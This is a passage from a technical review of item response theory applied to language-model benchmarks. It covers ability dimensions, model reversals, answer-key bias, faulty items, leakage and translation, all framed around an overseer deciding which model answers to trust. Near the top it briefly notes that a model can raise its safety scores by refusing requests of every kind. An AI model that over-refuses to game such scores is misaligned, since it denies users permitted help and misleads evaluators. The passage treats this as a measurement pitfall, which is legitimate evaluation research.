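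The same gap can matter near a routing threshold. An overseer who accepts 1,000 answers with a predicted success rate of 90% expects 100 errors, but would get about 126 if the true rate were about 87%. The effect grows with discrimination. For items with a = 2, the true rate would be about 84%, and there would be about 159 errors.

For 83.5% of the panel, the two estimated abilities are within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other, but some models have much larger gaps. Qwen2-72B, which *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* describes as tuned for reasoning, has a STEM ability 0.88 higher than its non-STEM ability. An overseer who measured it on STEM items and then used that ability for history or law would predict a 90% chance of a correct answer where the true chance, at a = 1, is 79%, so the error rate would be about twice what they expected. A short test in each field would reveal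 such a gap before deployment.

In the safety rows, one ability is inadequate for almost any purpose. How strictly a model refuses harmful requests barely predicts how truthful it is, so the overseer needs a separate θ for each. A combined safety score can also mislead, because a model can improve its results on several benchmarks just by refusing more requests of every kind.

### How the panel shapes the answer

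A correlation between abilities describes the panel as well as the tests. Suppose each model's mathematics ability is its general strength plus a particular skill in mathematics, and its history ability is the same general strength plus a particular skill in history. Let each particular skill have a standard deviation of 0.3 and be independent of everything else. In a panel where general strength has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between the two abilities is

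1² / (1² + 0.3²) = 0.92.

In a panel of similarly strong models, where general strength has a standard deviation of only 0.3, the correlation is 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.50. Factor analysis would find one dominant ability in the first panel and give much more weight to the particular skills in the second. But the gap between mathematics and history has the same standard deviation in both panels, 0.42 on the original scale.

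For an overseer, the gap matters more than the correlation. A high correlation in a panel that ranges from very weak to very strong models doesn't imply that the few strong models under consideration are equally able in all subjects. Rescaling each panel's abilities to a standard deviation of 1 can also hide the gap, because it makes a gap of 0.42 look smaller in the wide panel.

The MMLU panels span a very wide range of model sizes, from 3.2 million to more than 180 billion parameters in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* and from 1 billion to 238 billion in the study by Xie and colleagues. Both panels should therefore tend to produce one dominant factor. The safety panel is also wide, from 1 billion to about a trillion parameters, but shows several factors. This suggests that general strength has less influence on whether a model refuses a request than on whether it knows a fact. A direct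 test of the effect of panel width would compare results on the same items for a wide panel and a narrow panel drawn from it.

Another difficulty is that the panel contains many near-copies. About 98% of the models that Xie and colleagues studied are community variants, many of them descended from a few base models. If one popular base model is unusually good at mathematics, its hundreds of descendants will be too. The analysis may then produce a mathematics factor that mostly separates one family from the others.

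Near-copies also make the estimates look more certain than they are. If the 50 combinations of base family and size behind the 0.965 correlation were independent models, its usual 95% interval would be about 0.94 to 0.98, and the standard deviation of the gap could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.35. One ability would still be too few, but the size of the error near a threshold would be less certain than the published figure makes it appear.

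Item difficulties also depend on which generation of models is in the panel. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* calibrates the items separately on 99 early models, such as Pythia and Llama-2, and on 606 later ones, such as Llama-3 and Qwen2. If the same single ability explained the scores in both groups, the two sets of difficulties should differ only by noise and a linear rescaling, and their correlation should be about 0.967. The observed correlation was 0.832. Some items had become easier or harder relative to the others, so a scale built on one generation gives a distorted order of difficulty for the next. The newest models in that panel date from 2024, and the order may have changed since.

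### Averages and single items

All these methods look for abilities that affect many items at once. They can miss a peculiarity that affects a model's chance of success on a single item, even if every item has such a peculiarity.

Suppose the log-odds of success on each item include a quirk specific to that pair of model and item, with a standard deviation of 1, independent of all the other quirks. The average quirk over the 3,153 STEM items would have a standard deviation of 1/√3,153, or about 0.02, so the quirks would hardly change the correlation between STEM and non-STEM ability. Because no two items share a quirk, factor analysis would find no extra factor, and a response model with more abilities would predict hidden answers no better. But on a boundary item, a quirk of one standard deviation would move the true chance of success from 50% to 73% or 27%, a change of 23 points, compared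 with 7 points for the gap between STEM and non-STEM ability.

MMLU gives some evidence of differences at this level. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* compares models from different families within the same tenth of overall ability, to see whether each item is equally hard for them. It classifies 30% of the items as noticeably easier or harder for Yi models than for Llama models, 43% for Mixtral and 45% for Solar. The proportion is about seven percentage points higher among STEM items, so a separate STEM ability may account for some of these differences, but it can't account for most of them because many of the items are outside STEM.

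## When models swap places on individual questions

If one ability accounts for all results and every item has positive discrimination, the abler of two models has the higher chance of success on every item. In the two-parameter model, the log-odds of success are a(θ − b), where θ is the model's ability, a is the item's discrimination and b is its difficulty. For two models with abilities θ₁ and θ₂, the difficulty cancels and their log-odds on the same item differ by a(θ₁ − θ₂). A positive a changes the size of this difference but not its sign.

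Some MMLU items are easier for Yi models and others for Llama models of the same overall ability, which suggests that the ranking of models sometimes reverses from one question to another. If the ranking were the same on every question, an overseer could always use the strongest available model and would gain nothing by consulting a weaker one on questions that are hard for the strongest. To confirm that the ranking reverses, an analyst has to separate real reversals from luck.

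### Reversals by chance

Even with a fixed order, the weaker model will sometimes be right where the stronger one is wrong. On an item with a = 1 and b = 0, a model with θ = 1 succeeds 73% of the time. Under local independence, that figure is the same whether or not a weaker model with θ = 0 gets the item right, so the stronger model misses 27% of such items that the weaker one gets right. If b = 2 instead, the stronger model misses 73% of the items the weaker one gets right.

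In *A Geometric Lens on LLM Abilities through Joint Embedding Item Response Theory*, Yao, Jarvis and colleagues (2026) treat these swaps as evidence against a single ranking of models. For each pair of models, they took the questions the weaker model answered correctly and calculated the share that the stronger model got wrong. They argue that this share would be close to zero if the models had a fixed order. On the mathematics benchmarks MathQA and GSM8K, it was well above zero for many pairs.

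This test refutes only a strict order with no element of chance, as in Guttman's step-shaped curves. The Rasch model also has a single order of ability, but it predicts shares of 27% or 73%, depending on the items. To test the Rasch model, an analyst would have to compare the observed shares with those that a fitted one-ability model predicts.

The number of disagreements between two models is also weak evidence. Phi and DeepSeek, which have nearly equal scores on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), differ on 2,158 of 5,761 items. If all the items were equally hard, two models with 56% accuracy would differ on about 2,840 of them by chance. Real items vary in difficulty, which lowers the number expected by chance, but how much lower depends on the fitted difficulties.

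A better test looks at the items that only one of two models answers correctly. If the models have equal ability, they have the same chance of answering any given item correctly, whatever its difficulty and discrimination. Each model should therefore be the correct one on about half of these items, including within any group of items that the analyst selects without looking at the results.

Figures from Luo and colleagues show that Phi and DeepSeek fail this test. Over the whole benchmark, each won about half of the disagreements. But on 250 questions about adjective order, Phi was right 92.0% of the time and DeepSeek 56.0%. Phi got only 20 of these questions wrong, so DeepSeek won at most 20 disagreements. If DeepSeek won all 20, Phi won 110, so Phi's share was at least 84%. On 250 questions about geometric shapes, Phi scored 21.6% and DeepSeek 55.6%, and by the same reasoning DeepSeek won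 at least 72% of the disagreements.

Models do swap places between tasks, since gaps of 36 and 34 points on 250 questions are too large to be luck. They are more than eight standard errors if the questions are independent. The 1,348 models form more than 900,000 pairs, which makes about 22 million comparisons across the benchmark's 24 tasks. Luck could produce some large gaps among that many comparisons, but even the largest would be smaller than eight standard errors.

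Repeated training can show whether models really swap places on single questions. One run of a model is a noisy guide to its chance of success on one question, so *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (2021) pretrained ten models of each size with different random seeds and fine-tuned each of them five times. The average over those runs estimates the success rate on each question for a model of that size. Larger models still did worse than smaller ones on some questions. The models were far smaller than current ones, but few later studies have separated luck from real reversals so directly.

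### Items with zero or negative discrimination

Yao and colleagues also looked for items that break the rule of positive discrimination. Their data come from *EmbedLLM* (2024), which learns a vector for each language model to predict its answers. The dataset covers 112 models, including Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, on ten benchmarks. Yao and colleagues fitted a two-parameter item response model to the answers to 3,000 test questions and allowed discriminations of either sign. Many items had discriminations near zero, and many had negative ones.

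An item with zero discrimination is compatible with a single ability, because it only means that stronger and weaker models do equally well on it, as when a multiple-choice question is so hard that every model guesses. A negative discrimination, if real, does break the order, because weaker models then do better on the item than stronger ones. But with 112 models, the standard error of a discrimination near zero is at least 0.19, so an item whose true discrimination is 0.2 would have a negative estimate about one time in seven. A wrong answer key can also produce negative values.

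The fitted model also gave near-unanimous predictions, with all models right or all wrong, on 1,275 of the 3,000 items (42.5%). The models' actual results were unanimous on only 80 (2.7%). Yao and colleagues conclude that a single ability can't describe the data, but there are at least two other explanations.

One is that they counted a probability below 50% as a prediction of failure. Suppose a fifth of the models solve an item and ability hardly affects which ones do. The best prediction is then P = 0.2 for every model. Their rule counts this as predicting that all 112 models fail, but the response model's probabilities add up to about 22 successes, which matches the number of models that solve the item.

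The other is a bad fit. If regularisation is weak, meaning the priors or penalties are too loose to restrain extreme values, difficulties and discriminations can become so extreme that P is close to 0 or 1 for every model. A well-fitted two-parameter model can't do this on an item with mixed results, because at the most probable difficulty the predicted number of successes equals the actual number, as in the Rasch model. Near-certain predictions on items that split the panel would therefore point to a problem with the estimation and wouldn't show that the models have a second ability.

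Another result from Yao and colleagues suggests that differences in discrimination between items matter little here. They fitted response models to the test answers and measured accuracy on those same answers. The one-parameter model predicted 81.1% of the answers correctly, and giving each item its own discrimination raised this only to 81.6%. The improvement should have been larger if strong reversals were common, provided this fit allowed negative discriminations, as their main fit did.

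Response models with 64 to 128 abilities reached between 89% and 93% in the same comparison, which Yao and colleagues present as evidence for many abilities. But a model with 128 abilities can in principle reproduce any table of answers from 112 test-takers, even a random one. Testing whether the extra abilities are real therefore requires answers that were withheld from the fitting.

### Direction for subject, length for difficulty

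To allow models to swap places, Yao and colleagues built a response model called JE-IRT (joint embedding IRT). It represents each AI model by a vector E_M and each question by a vector E_Q in the same space. The direction of E_Q stands for what the question is about, and its length, ‖E_Q‖, for how hard it is. A model's ability on a question is the length of E_M measured along the question's direction:

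Θ = (E_Q · E_M) / ‖E_Q‖

The probability of success then has the Rasch form, with the question's length as its difficulty:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Θ − ‖E_Q‖)))

Suppose the space has two dimensions, one for mathematics and one for history. Model A has the vector (3, 1) and model B has (1, 3). On a mathematics question of length 2, A's ability is 3 and B's is 1, so their chances of success are 73% and 27%. On a history question of the same length, the chances are reversed. On a question of length 2 that draws equally on both subjects, each model has an ability of 2.83 and a 70% chance of success. Lengthening the mathematics question from 2 to 4 reduces A's chance from 73% to 27%.

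In practice, the dimensions have no names. A text encoder turns the question into numbers, and a small neural network turns those into E_Q. Training adjusts the network and the models' vectors to predict recorded answers. Because E_Q depends only on the question's text, JE-IRT can make predictions for questions that no model has answered. JE-IRT is a multidimensional IRT model in which every item's discrimination vector has length 1.

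Yao and colleagues measured how accurately they could predict models' answers to new questions from the ten benchmarks. They counted a prediction as correct if it gave a model more than a 50% chance on a question it answered correctly, or less than 50% on one it got wrong. Accuracy peaked at around 256 dimensions. They show the result for all 112 models only as a graph, but the average for ten randomly chosen models was 74.7%. The table compares this average with the accuracy of simpler rules.

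| Basis of the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Each model's more common result | 63.6% |
| The more common result in each benchmark | 71.1% |
| *EmbedLLM*, from the question's text | 74.1% |
| JE-IRT, from the question's text (ten models) | 74.7% |
| One ability per model, fitted to the same answers it predicts | 81.1% |

The two text-based predictors are 3.0 and 3.6 percentage points more accurate than a rule that uses only the benchmark's usual result. That rule is 7.5 points more accurate than one that uses only the model's usual result. Most of the predictors' gain over the model's usual result could therefore come from recognising the type of task. The gap between JE-IRT and *EmbedLLM* is too small to interpret, since the 74.7% covers only ten models, whose accuracies had a standard deviation of 2.1 points.

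The comparison with the last row is not quite fair, because that model was fitted to the same answers it predicts. But it estimated only one number per question from 112 answers, so overfitting should have inflated its accuracy only slightly. A response model with one ability and good estimates of difficulty therefore predicts better than one with 256 dimensions that relies on the text of the questions. For new questions, the main obstacle is estimating difficulty, and adding abilities doesn't remove it.

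More training questions of the same kind may not help much either. In *EmbedLLM*'s tests, accuracy rose from 64.4% with the smallest training set to 73.3% with the second smallest, but the next five increases in size added less than a percentage point in total.

Accuracy at a 50% cut-off can understate how useful a predictor is to an overseer. Suppose a model is right on 80% of a benchmark, and a predictor correctly divides the questions into one half with a 95% chance of success and another half with a 65% chance. It would still predict success on every question, so its accuracy would be 80%, the same as if it gave every question an 80% chance. But an overseer could use it to choose the riskier half for review. The AUC for each model within each benchmark would directly measure how well the predictor ranks questions by risk.

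Yao and colleagues report an AUC of 0.73 to 0.77 for predicting failure from a question's length alone. This figure pools all the models and benchmarks, so it partly reflects differences in difficulty between benchmarks. On ASDiv, a set of simple arithmetic word problems, the 112 models averaged about 4%. JE-IRT predicts failure for almost every answer there, which improves the pooled AUC without distinguishing one ASDiv question from another. Such a low score on simple problems suggests trouble with the answer format or the scoring more than with arithmetic.

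Choosing a model for each question gives stronger evidence of real reversals. If the models ranked the same on every question, no method of choosing could beat always using the best one. Always using the model with the highest average accuracy answered 55.6% of the test questions correctly. Using the best model for each benchmark raised this to 62.0%, and using the model with the highest JE-IRT probability for each question raised it to 65.2%. JE-IRT chose from the text of new questions, so its gain over the single model can't come from fitting noise in their answers. Choosing by benchmark alone gives about two thirds of that gain.

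### Distances between models and items

Luo and colleagues use a different geometry, the latent space item response model (LSIRM), for the 1,348 models and 5,761 items in their BBH data. It places models and items as points on a two-dimensional map and lowers a model's chance of success on distant items. The log-odds that model m answers item i correctly are

θ_m + β_i − ‖z_m − w_i‖,

where β_i is the item's easiness (the negative of difficulty), z_m is the model's position, w_i is the item's position, and the last term is the distance between them. If θ + β is 2 for two models, and one is 0.5 from the item and the other 2.5, their chances of success are 82% and 38%.

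Since distance always lowers a model's predicted chance of a correct answer, θ alone no longer measures overall strength. In a version of LSIRM with extra terms for the correct answer, DeepSeek and Phi have nearly equal scores, but DeepSeek's θ is 3.9 and Phi's is −0.6. DeepSeek's average distance from the items is 4.8, compared with 2.7 for Phi, which offsets much of the difference in θ.

Unlike JE-IRT, LSIRM estimates each question's position from the models' answers. It can't place a new question on the map until some models have answered it, so it is mainly useful for finding patterns in existing results.

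The map can distinguish models with nearly equal average scores. Two 70-billion-parameter descendants of Llama 3, OpenBuddy and Smaug, answered 3,743 and 3,736 items correctly. OpenBuddy did better on adjective order, and Smaug did better on logic puzzles with three objects. An overseer choosing between them would want to know which task the deployment resembles.

### Maps that follow the answer key

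Positions on the map often reflect something other than skill, such as which answer is correct. In a BBH task about following directions, the 250 items form two clusters, one with the 145 items whose correct answer is "No" and the other with the 105 whose correct answer is "Yes". Luo and colleagues did not give LSIRM the correct answers, so the clusters reflect only which models succeeded on which items.

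To measure this pattern, they took each item's ten nearest neighbours from the same task and counted how many had the same correct answer as the item. They rescaled the result so that 0 is what a randomly shuffled answer key would give and 1 means that all the neighbours match. The value was 0.96 for yes-or-no items, 0.89 for true-or-false items, 0.70 for items answered "valid" or "invalid", and 0.37 for items with lettered options.

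Results on the Web of Lies puzzles show how such clusters arise. BgGPT was right on all 122 items whose answer is "Yes" and wrong on all 128 whose answer is "No", as a model that always answers "Yes" would be. Hebrew-Gemma had the opposite result on every item. The two models swap places on all 250 items, but this isn't evidence that either has a skill the other lacks. A third model, calme, was right on 111 of the "Yes" items and 118 of the "No" items.

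The same effect occurs with lettered options. Two variants of Mistral 7B differed by only four right answers on 250 questions about humorous misspellings of names. One was about 30 percentage points better when the correct option was A, and the other was about 35 points better when it was C.

The scoring method contributes to the pattern. In multiple-choice tests, evaluators often compare the probabilities a model assigns to the answer labels, such as "(A)" and "(B)", or to the full text of the options. Luo and colleagues tried both with identical prompts on 2,399 items from four benchmarks. With 17 open-weight models from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Falcon and SmolLM families, scoring the labels instead of the full text raised the match between map position and answer key by 0.063 (95% interval 0.037 to 0.095). Adding one very small model, which performed near chance, increased the difference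 to 0.091.

A fixed bias toward certain letters doesn't fully explain this. When the researchers reassigned the labels but left the options in place, the 18 models kept the same option 57% of the time and the same label only 19% of the time. Some models may have chosen by position, which this experiment can't separate from content. Switching from text to labels also changes the length of the answer whose probability the evaluator computes, which may affect the results.

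### Removing the answer effect from a ranking

Luo and colleagues then added a term to LSIRM for each model's tendency to do better or worse when a particular answer is correct. The average effect was +0.84 log-odds for Phi and −1.30 for DeepSeek. When they removed this effect from the scores and left every other estimate unchanged, Phi fell from 396th to 814th place among the 1,348 models and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th. The median model moved 61 places.

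These corrected ranks depend heavily on how the analyst defines the effect. When Luo and colleagues let each answer's effect vary between tasks, removing it moved the median model only 22 places, and Phi and DeepSeek ended up 615th and 229th. The correction also lowered the rank correlation between label scoring and text scoring for the 17 models, from 0.98 to 0.88. An overseer therefore can't assume that removing the answer effect brings a ranking closer to the models' true order.

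An overseer who doesn't yet know the correct answer to a particular question can't look up the model's record on items with that answer, but they know which answer the model gave and can use the same records to judge it.

Suppose the correct answer is "Yes" for 100 questions and "No" for another 100, and a model gets 95% of the first group right but only 60% of the second. Its overall accuracy is 77.5%. It answers "Yes" 135 times and is right 95 times, or 70%. It answers "No" 65 times and is right 60 times, or 92%. An overseer who requires 90% accuracy could accept the "No" answers and send the "Yes" answers to a person, without estimating how difficult the questions are. The 70% and 92% figures hold only while the share of questions whose correct answer is "Yes" stays the same.

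### Prediction after allowing for the answer key

Some of the map's structure remains after accounting for the task and the answer key. Luo and colleagues tested this on 100 of their models by comparing two response models. The simpler one had a separate effect for each model on each of 107 combinations of task and correct answer. The fuller one added the two-dimensional map. They hid 57,400 of the 576,100 answers, fitted both response models to the rest, and repeated this ten times with different but overlapping sets of hidden answers.

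The map improved the predictions every time. The average log loss fell from 0.3538 to 0.3320, which means the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual results rose from 0.702 to 0.717. The Brier score fell from 0.1118 to 0.1047. The improvement in log loss, 0.022 nats per answer, is about the same as the gain from a second ability in the safety benchmarks.

The test doesn't show how much of the gain comes from models swapping places. Some of it may arise because the simpler response model gives every item the same discrimination. Distances on a map can partly make up for this, since moving an item can make success on it depend more strongly on general ability. A two-parameter model with the same 107 effects would have been a stricter comparison. The hidden answers also belonged to models and items that appeared elsewhere in the table, so the test doesn't show that a map would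 help with new questions.

### Success curves that suggest one order

The main evidence for a common order comes from Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), whose method, *ZipBench*, replaces a benchmark with a small selection of its items. Part of their theory assumes a single ability and a chance of success that never falls as ability rises. They checked these assumptions on MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, and two common-sense tests, HellaSwag and Winogrande, with 20 models on each.

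Huang and colleagues estimated each item's difficulty, sorted the items by it, and plotted each model's success rate along that order. Every model's success rate was high on the easy items, dropped around a certain difficulty, and was low beyond it. The drop came at a higher difficulty for stronger models. The researchers conclude that the models differ mainly in where the drop occurs and much less in which items they solve. They saw no sign of models with equal scores solving entirely different items.

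The curves support the idea that items hard for one model tend to be hard for others. They are less informative about swaps, because each trend line is a moving average over many items. If two models each solve half of a group of equally hard items, their curves are the same there whether they solve the same half or opposite halves. A steep drop would limit swaps, since both models would solve nearly all the easier items and fail nearly all the harder ones. But Huang and colleagues judge the curves by eye and don't measure how steep they are or how often pairs of models disagree.

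The item difficulties also come from a response model with a vector for each AI model and each item, so AI models can differ in more than one way. Huang and colleagues warn that a benchmark that is half language and half mathematics would break the assumption. BBH, with its 24 tasks and several answer formats, is closer to that case than HellaSwag or Winogrande. The curves from Huang and colleagues are therefore compatible with the reversals in BBH, since models can agree broadly on which items are hard and still swap places on many of them.

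### When extra dimensions help

Extra dimensions help most when models differ consistently across a recognisable group of questions. An overseer can often capture such a difference without fitting a geometric model. In Yao and colleagues' tests, knowing which benchmark a question came from accounted for about two thirds of the improvement in both predicting answers and choosing models. A separate success rate for each type of task, estimated from a few hundred marked answers, is a sensible starting point and a good baseline for more complicated methods.

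The number of useful dimensions seems small compared with the number researchers fit. With one of its two text encoders, JE-IRT needed only 16 dimensions to match the accuracy of *EmbedLLM*, which uses 252. Yao and colleagues found that accuracy on new questions hardly improved after the first few dozen dimensions. They also found that the models' vectors spread over more directions as they allowed more dimensions, and they read this as a sign of diverse abilities. Noise would spread in the same way, so the accuracy is better evidence.

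A small panel makes the problem worse. Huang and colleagues built their short benchmarks from only 12 sets of answers, six from real models and six from majority votes among those models. The error in predicting full benchmark scores often rose as they added dimensions, and they settled on five.

Format effects are harder to detect than noise because they are stable. If a model tends to answer "Yes", a dimension that captures this tendency will pass a held-out test in the same format, but it may predict poorly when users ask open questions. An overseer can check for this by rewording a sample of questions so that the correct answer changes from "Yes" to "No", or by moving the correct option to another letter. If two models swap places when only the format changes, the dimension that separates them doesn't measure a skill.

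Once the questions have vectors, adding a new model takes little data, though accuracy depends on the text encoder. Yao and colleagues added six newer models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma 3 12B, by fitting one vector for each. With about 240 marked answers per model, accuracy was 73.5% with one encoder and 63.2% with the other. With the full training set of about 23,700 answers, it was 75.4% and 72.4%.

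Results on new kinds of questions are harder to predict. When Yao and colleagues left one benchmark out of the training data and predicted the results on it, their predictions became only a little less accurate for MathQA and LogiQA, a test of logical reading, but much less accurate for MMLU and for PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks. With one of the encoders, the questions in PIQA pointed in a very different direction from those in the other nine benchmarks, so the models' answers to those nine gave little information about their ability in that direction.

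## Faulty questions, changed conditions and models that hold back

An overseer can misjudge a model's competence even when a single ability describes the panel well. The answer key may be wrong, or the model may have guessed or seen the question in training. Some items may be near-copies of others, or become easier or harder when translated. The model may also behave differently in a test than in use. Most of these problems noticeably change the fitted parameters, but two different problems can change them in the same way.

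### Wrong keys and ambiguous questions

Suppose the answer key for a four-option item marks a wrong option as correct. Strong models choose the right option 90% of the time and weak models 40%, and wrong answers spread evenly over the other three options. Strong models then match the key about 3% of the time and weak models 20%. Recorded success falls as ability rises, so the item gets a negative discrimination. If the fitting program allows only positive values, the item will look extremely difficult and almost unrelated to ability.

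Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, explain why sound items shouldn't correlate negatively. Under the Rasch model, the covariance between the results on two items equals the covariance between their success probabilities across the panel. Both probabilities rise with ability, so the covariance can't be negative. They therefore flag items that correlate weakly or negatively with the rest and send them to experts. They applied this method to nine benchmarks, and in the best case 84% of the flagged items had evident flaws.

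About 5% of the questions in GSM8K are invalid, and when researchers revised the benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place. Wrong answer keys also limit how much competence a benchmark can measure. If 5% of the keys are wrong, a model that is always right will score about 95%, and an overseer who requires 98% will send all its answers to review.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for wrong keys in 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using the answers of 114 models released between 2023 and 2026. They used the four-parameter model, which adds an upper limit d to the guessing parameter c:

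P = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The limit d is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the answer key. Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from items that agreed with the models' overall ranking. They then fitted each item twice, once with d = 1, so that the curve rises toward 1 as ability increases, and once with d = 0, so that it falls toward 0. An item is suspicious if the falling curve makes the models' answers more probable than the rising curve does.

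This test flagged 874 of the 19,164 items left after filtering. Excluding items that were a matter of taste, 95% of the 200 most suspicious items had a wrong key. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% had either a wrong key or no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. One error came from a GSM8K question about two neighbours who each eat 4 apples a day for 30 days. The key gives 150 apples, but the right answer is 240, which is not among the options.

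GPT-5.4 judged which answer keys were wrong after reading other models' arguments for and against each one. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel hardly changed the ranking of items by suspicion, but strong models may share mistakes that affect both the flags and the judgements. Land and Bikel also checked the most suspicious items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 was mostly accurate but sometimes judged a key correct when the question was a matter of taste.

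Simpler methods find many of the same errors. Counting how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the answer key gave 91.5% precision in the top 200 questions. Sorting questions by low discrimination in a two-parameter fit gave 95% in the top 100 but only 72.5% in the top 200. Most of the evidence therefore comes from strong models disagreeing with the key, and a panel needs enough strong models to provide it. The precision of Land and Bikel's test in the top 100 fell from 98% to 90% with 29 models and to 71% with 7.

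A flag can also be a false alarm. The test flagged six of 165 items from GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-validated, graduate-level science questions. On those six, weak models seem to answer almost at random, while stronger ones converge on a plausible wrong option. Accuracy therefore falls as ability rises, as it does when the answer key is wrong. An overseer who deleted every flagged item would remove some questions that the best models reliably get wrong, and would then trust those models too much.

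Items that no model solves need checking as well. Land and Bikel inspected by hand the 27 items on which every generative model disagreed with the answer key. They judged the key to be wrong for 22 of them and the other five to be subjective. In these benchmarks, failure by every model indicated a bad question rather than a very hard one.

Hardy and colleagues rank suspicious items without fitting a response model. For each pair of items, they calculate the share of variation in one item that an increasing function of the other can explain, and give that share the sign of the association. They then average these values for each item. For right-or-wrong items, the result is close to a squared correlation that keeps its sign. The table shows how often each index ranked a known faulty item as more suspicious than a sound one.

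| Index | High school mathematics | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy and colleagues' index | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 |
| Average correlation with other items | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
| Correlation with the rest of the score | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| Two-parameter discrimination | 0.711 | 0.873 | 0.837 |

The new index is much better than discrimination on one benchmark and about equal on another. An ordinary average correlation does almost as well on all three benchmarks. The new index had the best average rank in repeated trials with only 50 models and 200 items, so it suits small panels. Like the other indices, it can show that an item doesn't fit with the rest, but a person has to find out why. It can also wrongly flag sound items if the benchmark measures several abilities. Truong and colleagues warn of the same problem with their own method.

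### Guessing and leaked questions

A high success rate on multiple-choice questions can come partly from luck. If a model knows the answers to 20% of a set of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest, it will get about 40% right, and half of its right answers will be guesses. Guessing appears in the fitted parameters as a lower limit, c, on the probability of a right answer that is well above zero. An overseer whose users ask open questions should expect this model to be right about 20% of the time.

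Zhou and colleagues used their neural estimator, PSN-IRT, to fit the four-parameter model to 41,871 items from 11 benchmarks. The three benchmarks with the highest average guessing rates, ARC-C, HellaSwag and MMLU, are all multiple choice. Chinese SimpleQA, a set of open factual questions, had the lowest. But HumanEval, which requires working code, had a higher average than GPQA Diamond, which offers four options. A model can hardly write a working program by luck, so the guessing parameter c must reflect something besides guessing. Perhaps even the weakest models in the panel could solve many of the HumanEval problems.

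Zhou and colleagues suggest that items with unusually high guessing rates may have leaked, meaning that models saw the questions or answers in training. This is possible, but it can't be established from the rates alone, because if nearly every model solves an item, the responses to it look the same whether it is easy, guessable or leaked.

The panel is also small. It has eight strong models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus, and four weak ones, such as Vicuna-7B, so each item has 12 answers from which to estimate four parameters. When Zhou and colleagues refitted random subsets of the items, the guessing rates correlated at 0.83 to 0.88 with those from the full fit. But both fits used the same 12 models, so the correlation doesn't show that another panel would give similar values.

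Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had trouble with the extra parameters even with data from about 170 models. On their eight safety benchmarks, a guessing parameter clearly improved the fit only for HarmBench, possibly because a lenient judge passes some bad answers. Adding an upper limit as well never helped, and some of those fits failed to find the best values.

The upper limit, d, is also hard to interpret. Zhou and colleagues found low values of d in GPQA Diamond and in TheoremQA, a set of science problems, and attribute them to flawed question design. But with a panel of 12 models, a low limit may only mean that the questions were too hard for those models. Land and Bikel, using a larger and newer panel, flagged only 4% of the GPQA items as suspect.

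A more direct test for leakage is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty that no model has seen. If the public questions have leaked, they will appear easier than the new ones. Suppose a model answers 90% of the public questions correctly and 70% of the new ones. The difference in log-odds is ln(0.9/0.1) − ln(0.7/0.3) = 1.35, so with a discrimination of 1, the leaked questions look 1.35 units too easy for this model. An overseer who relied on them would expect 10 errors in 100 new inputs and get 30. If the whole panel has seen the questions, their estimated difficulties will be too low, but if only one model has seen them, the difficulties will hardly change and that model's estimated ability will be too high.

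Wrong answer keys can also reveal leakage, because a model that has learned the key will tend to repeat its mistakes. Land and Bikel applied this to reward models, which score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the keys the audit flagged on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for other reward models. Its training data contained 40 million pairs from public preference datasets, which may overlap with the benchmarks. But its developers may instead have tuned it towards this kind of benchmark without using the actual questions, and its answers don't show which explanation is right.

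### Shared passages and near-duplicates

Questions that share a passage can violate local independence, which makes estimates of ability look too certain. If a model misreads one passage and gets all five questions about it wrong, the response model treats the five wrong answers as separate pieces of evidence, so its standard errors are too small.

The size of the error depends on how strongly the results still correlate once ability is accounted for. If items come in groups of m, and two items in a group have a remaining correlation of ρ, the variance of the average score is

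1 + (m − 1)ρ

times what the response model assumes. With five questions per passage and ρ = 0.2, this factor is 1.8, so the true standard error is about a third larger than the stated one. With nine near-duplicates and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 5, and the standard error is more than twice as large. A stated standard error of 0.14 for ability would really be 0.31. Exact copies would make nine items worth no more than one.

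Benchmarks contain such groups. RM-Bench, which tests reward models, has one good and one bad answer to each prompt, each written in three styles. Pairing every good version with every bad version gives nine items. Land and Bikel found that a mistake in the original pair carries over to its variants, so faulty items can also come in groups. Four of the 27 items that no generative model solved were versions of the same arithmetic question.

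Psychometricians look for dependence between two items with Q3, the correlation between the items' residuals, which Wendy Yen introduced in 1984. Q3 needs careful interpretation on a short test because the analyst estimates ability from the same answers. The residuals therefore nearly cancel out, and the average Q3 for n items is about −1/(n − 1). *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) reports averages of −0.163 and −0.164 for two seven-item scales of digital skills, close to the expected −0.167. No pair exceeded the common cut-off of 0.20, but a pair could be far above the average and still fall below that cut-off.

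On long benchmarks, many pairs of items will also look dependent by chance. With 114 models, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.09, and Land and Bikel's items form 220 million pairs, so chance alone would put millions of them above 0.20. It makes more sense to test only pairs that share a passage, template or source. If those are dependent, the analyst can treat each group of dependent items as a single item or keep one item from it.

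### The same questions in another language

Invariance has to hold under changed conditions as well as for new test-takers. Translation is a useful test because the same models can answer the same questions in several languages. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) uses translated versions of two benchmarks. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and the part of Global MMLU used in the paper has 400 questions in seven languages, divided into six fields. About 100 instruction-tuned models with fewer than 20 billion parameters answered each benchmark, which gave 53 tables of answers, one for each language in MGSM and one for each combination of language and field in Global MMLU.

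They fitted each table separately and then compared the items' parameters across languages. The table shows the average rank correlation between two languages.

| Parameter | MGSM | Global MMLU |
|---|---|---|
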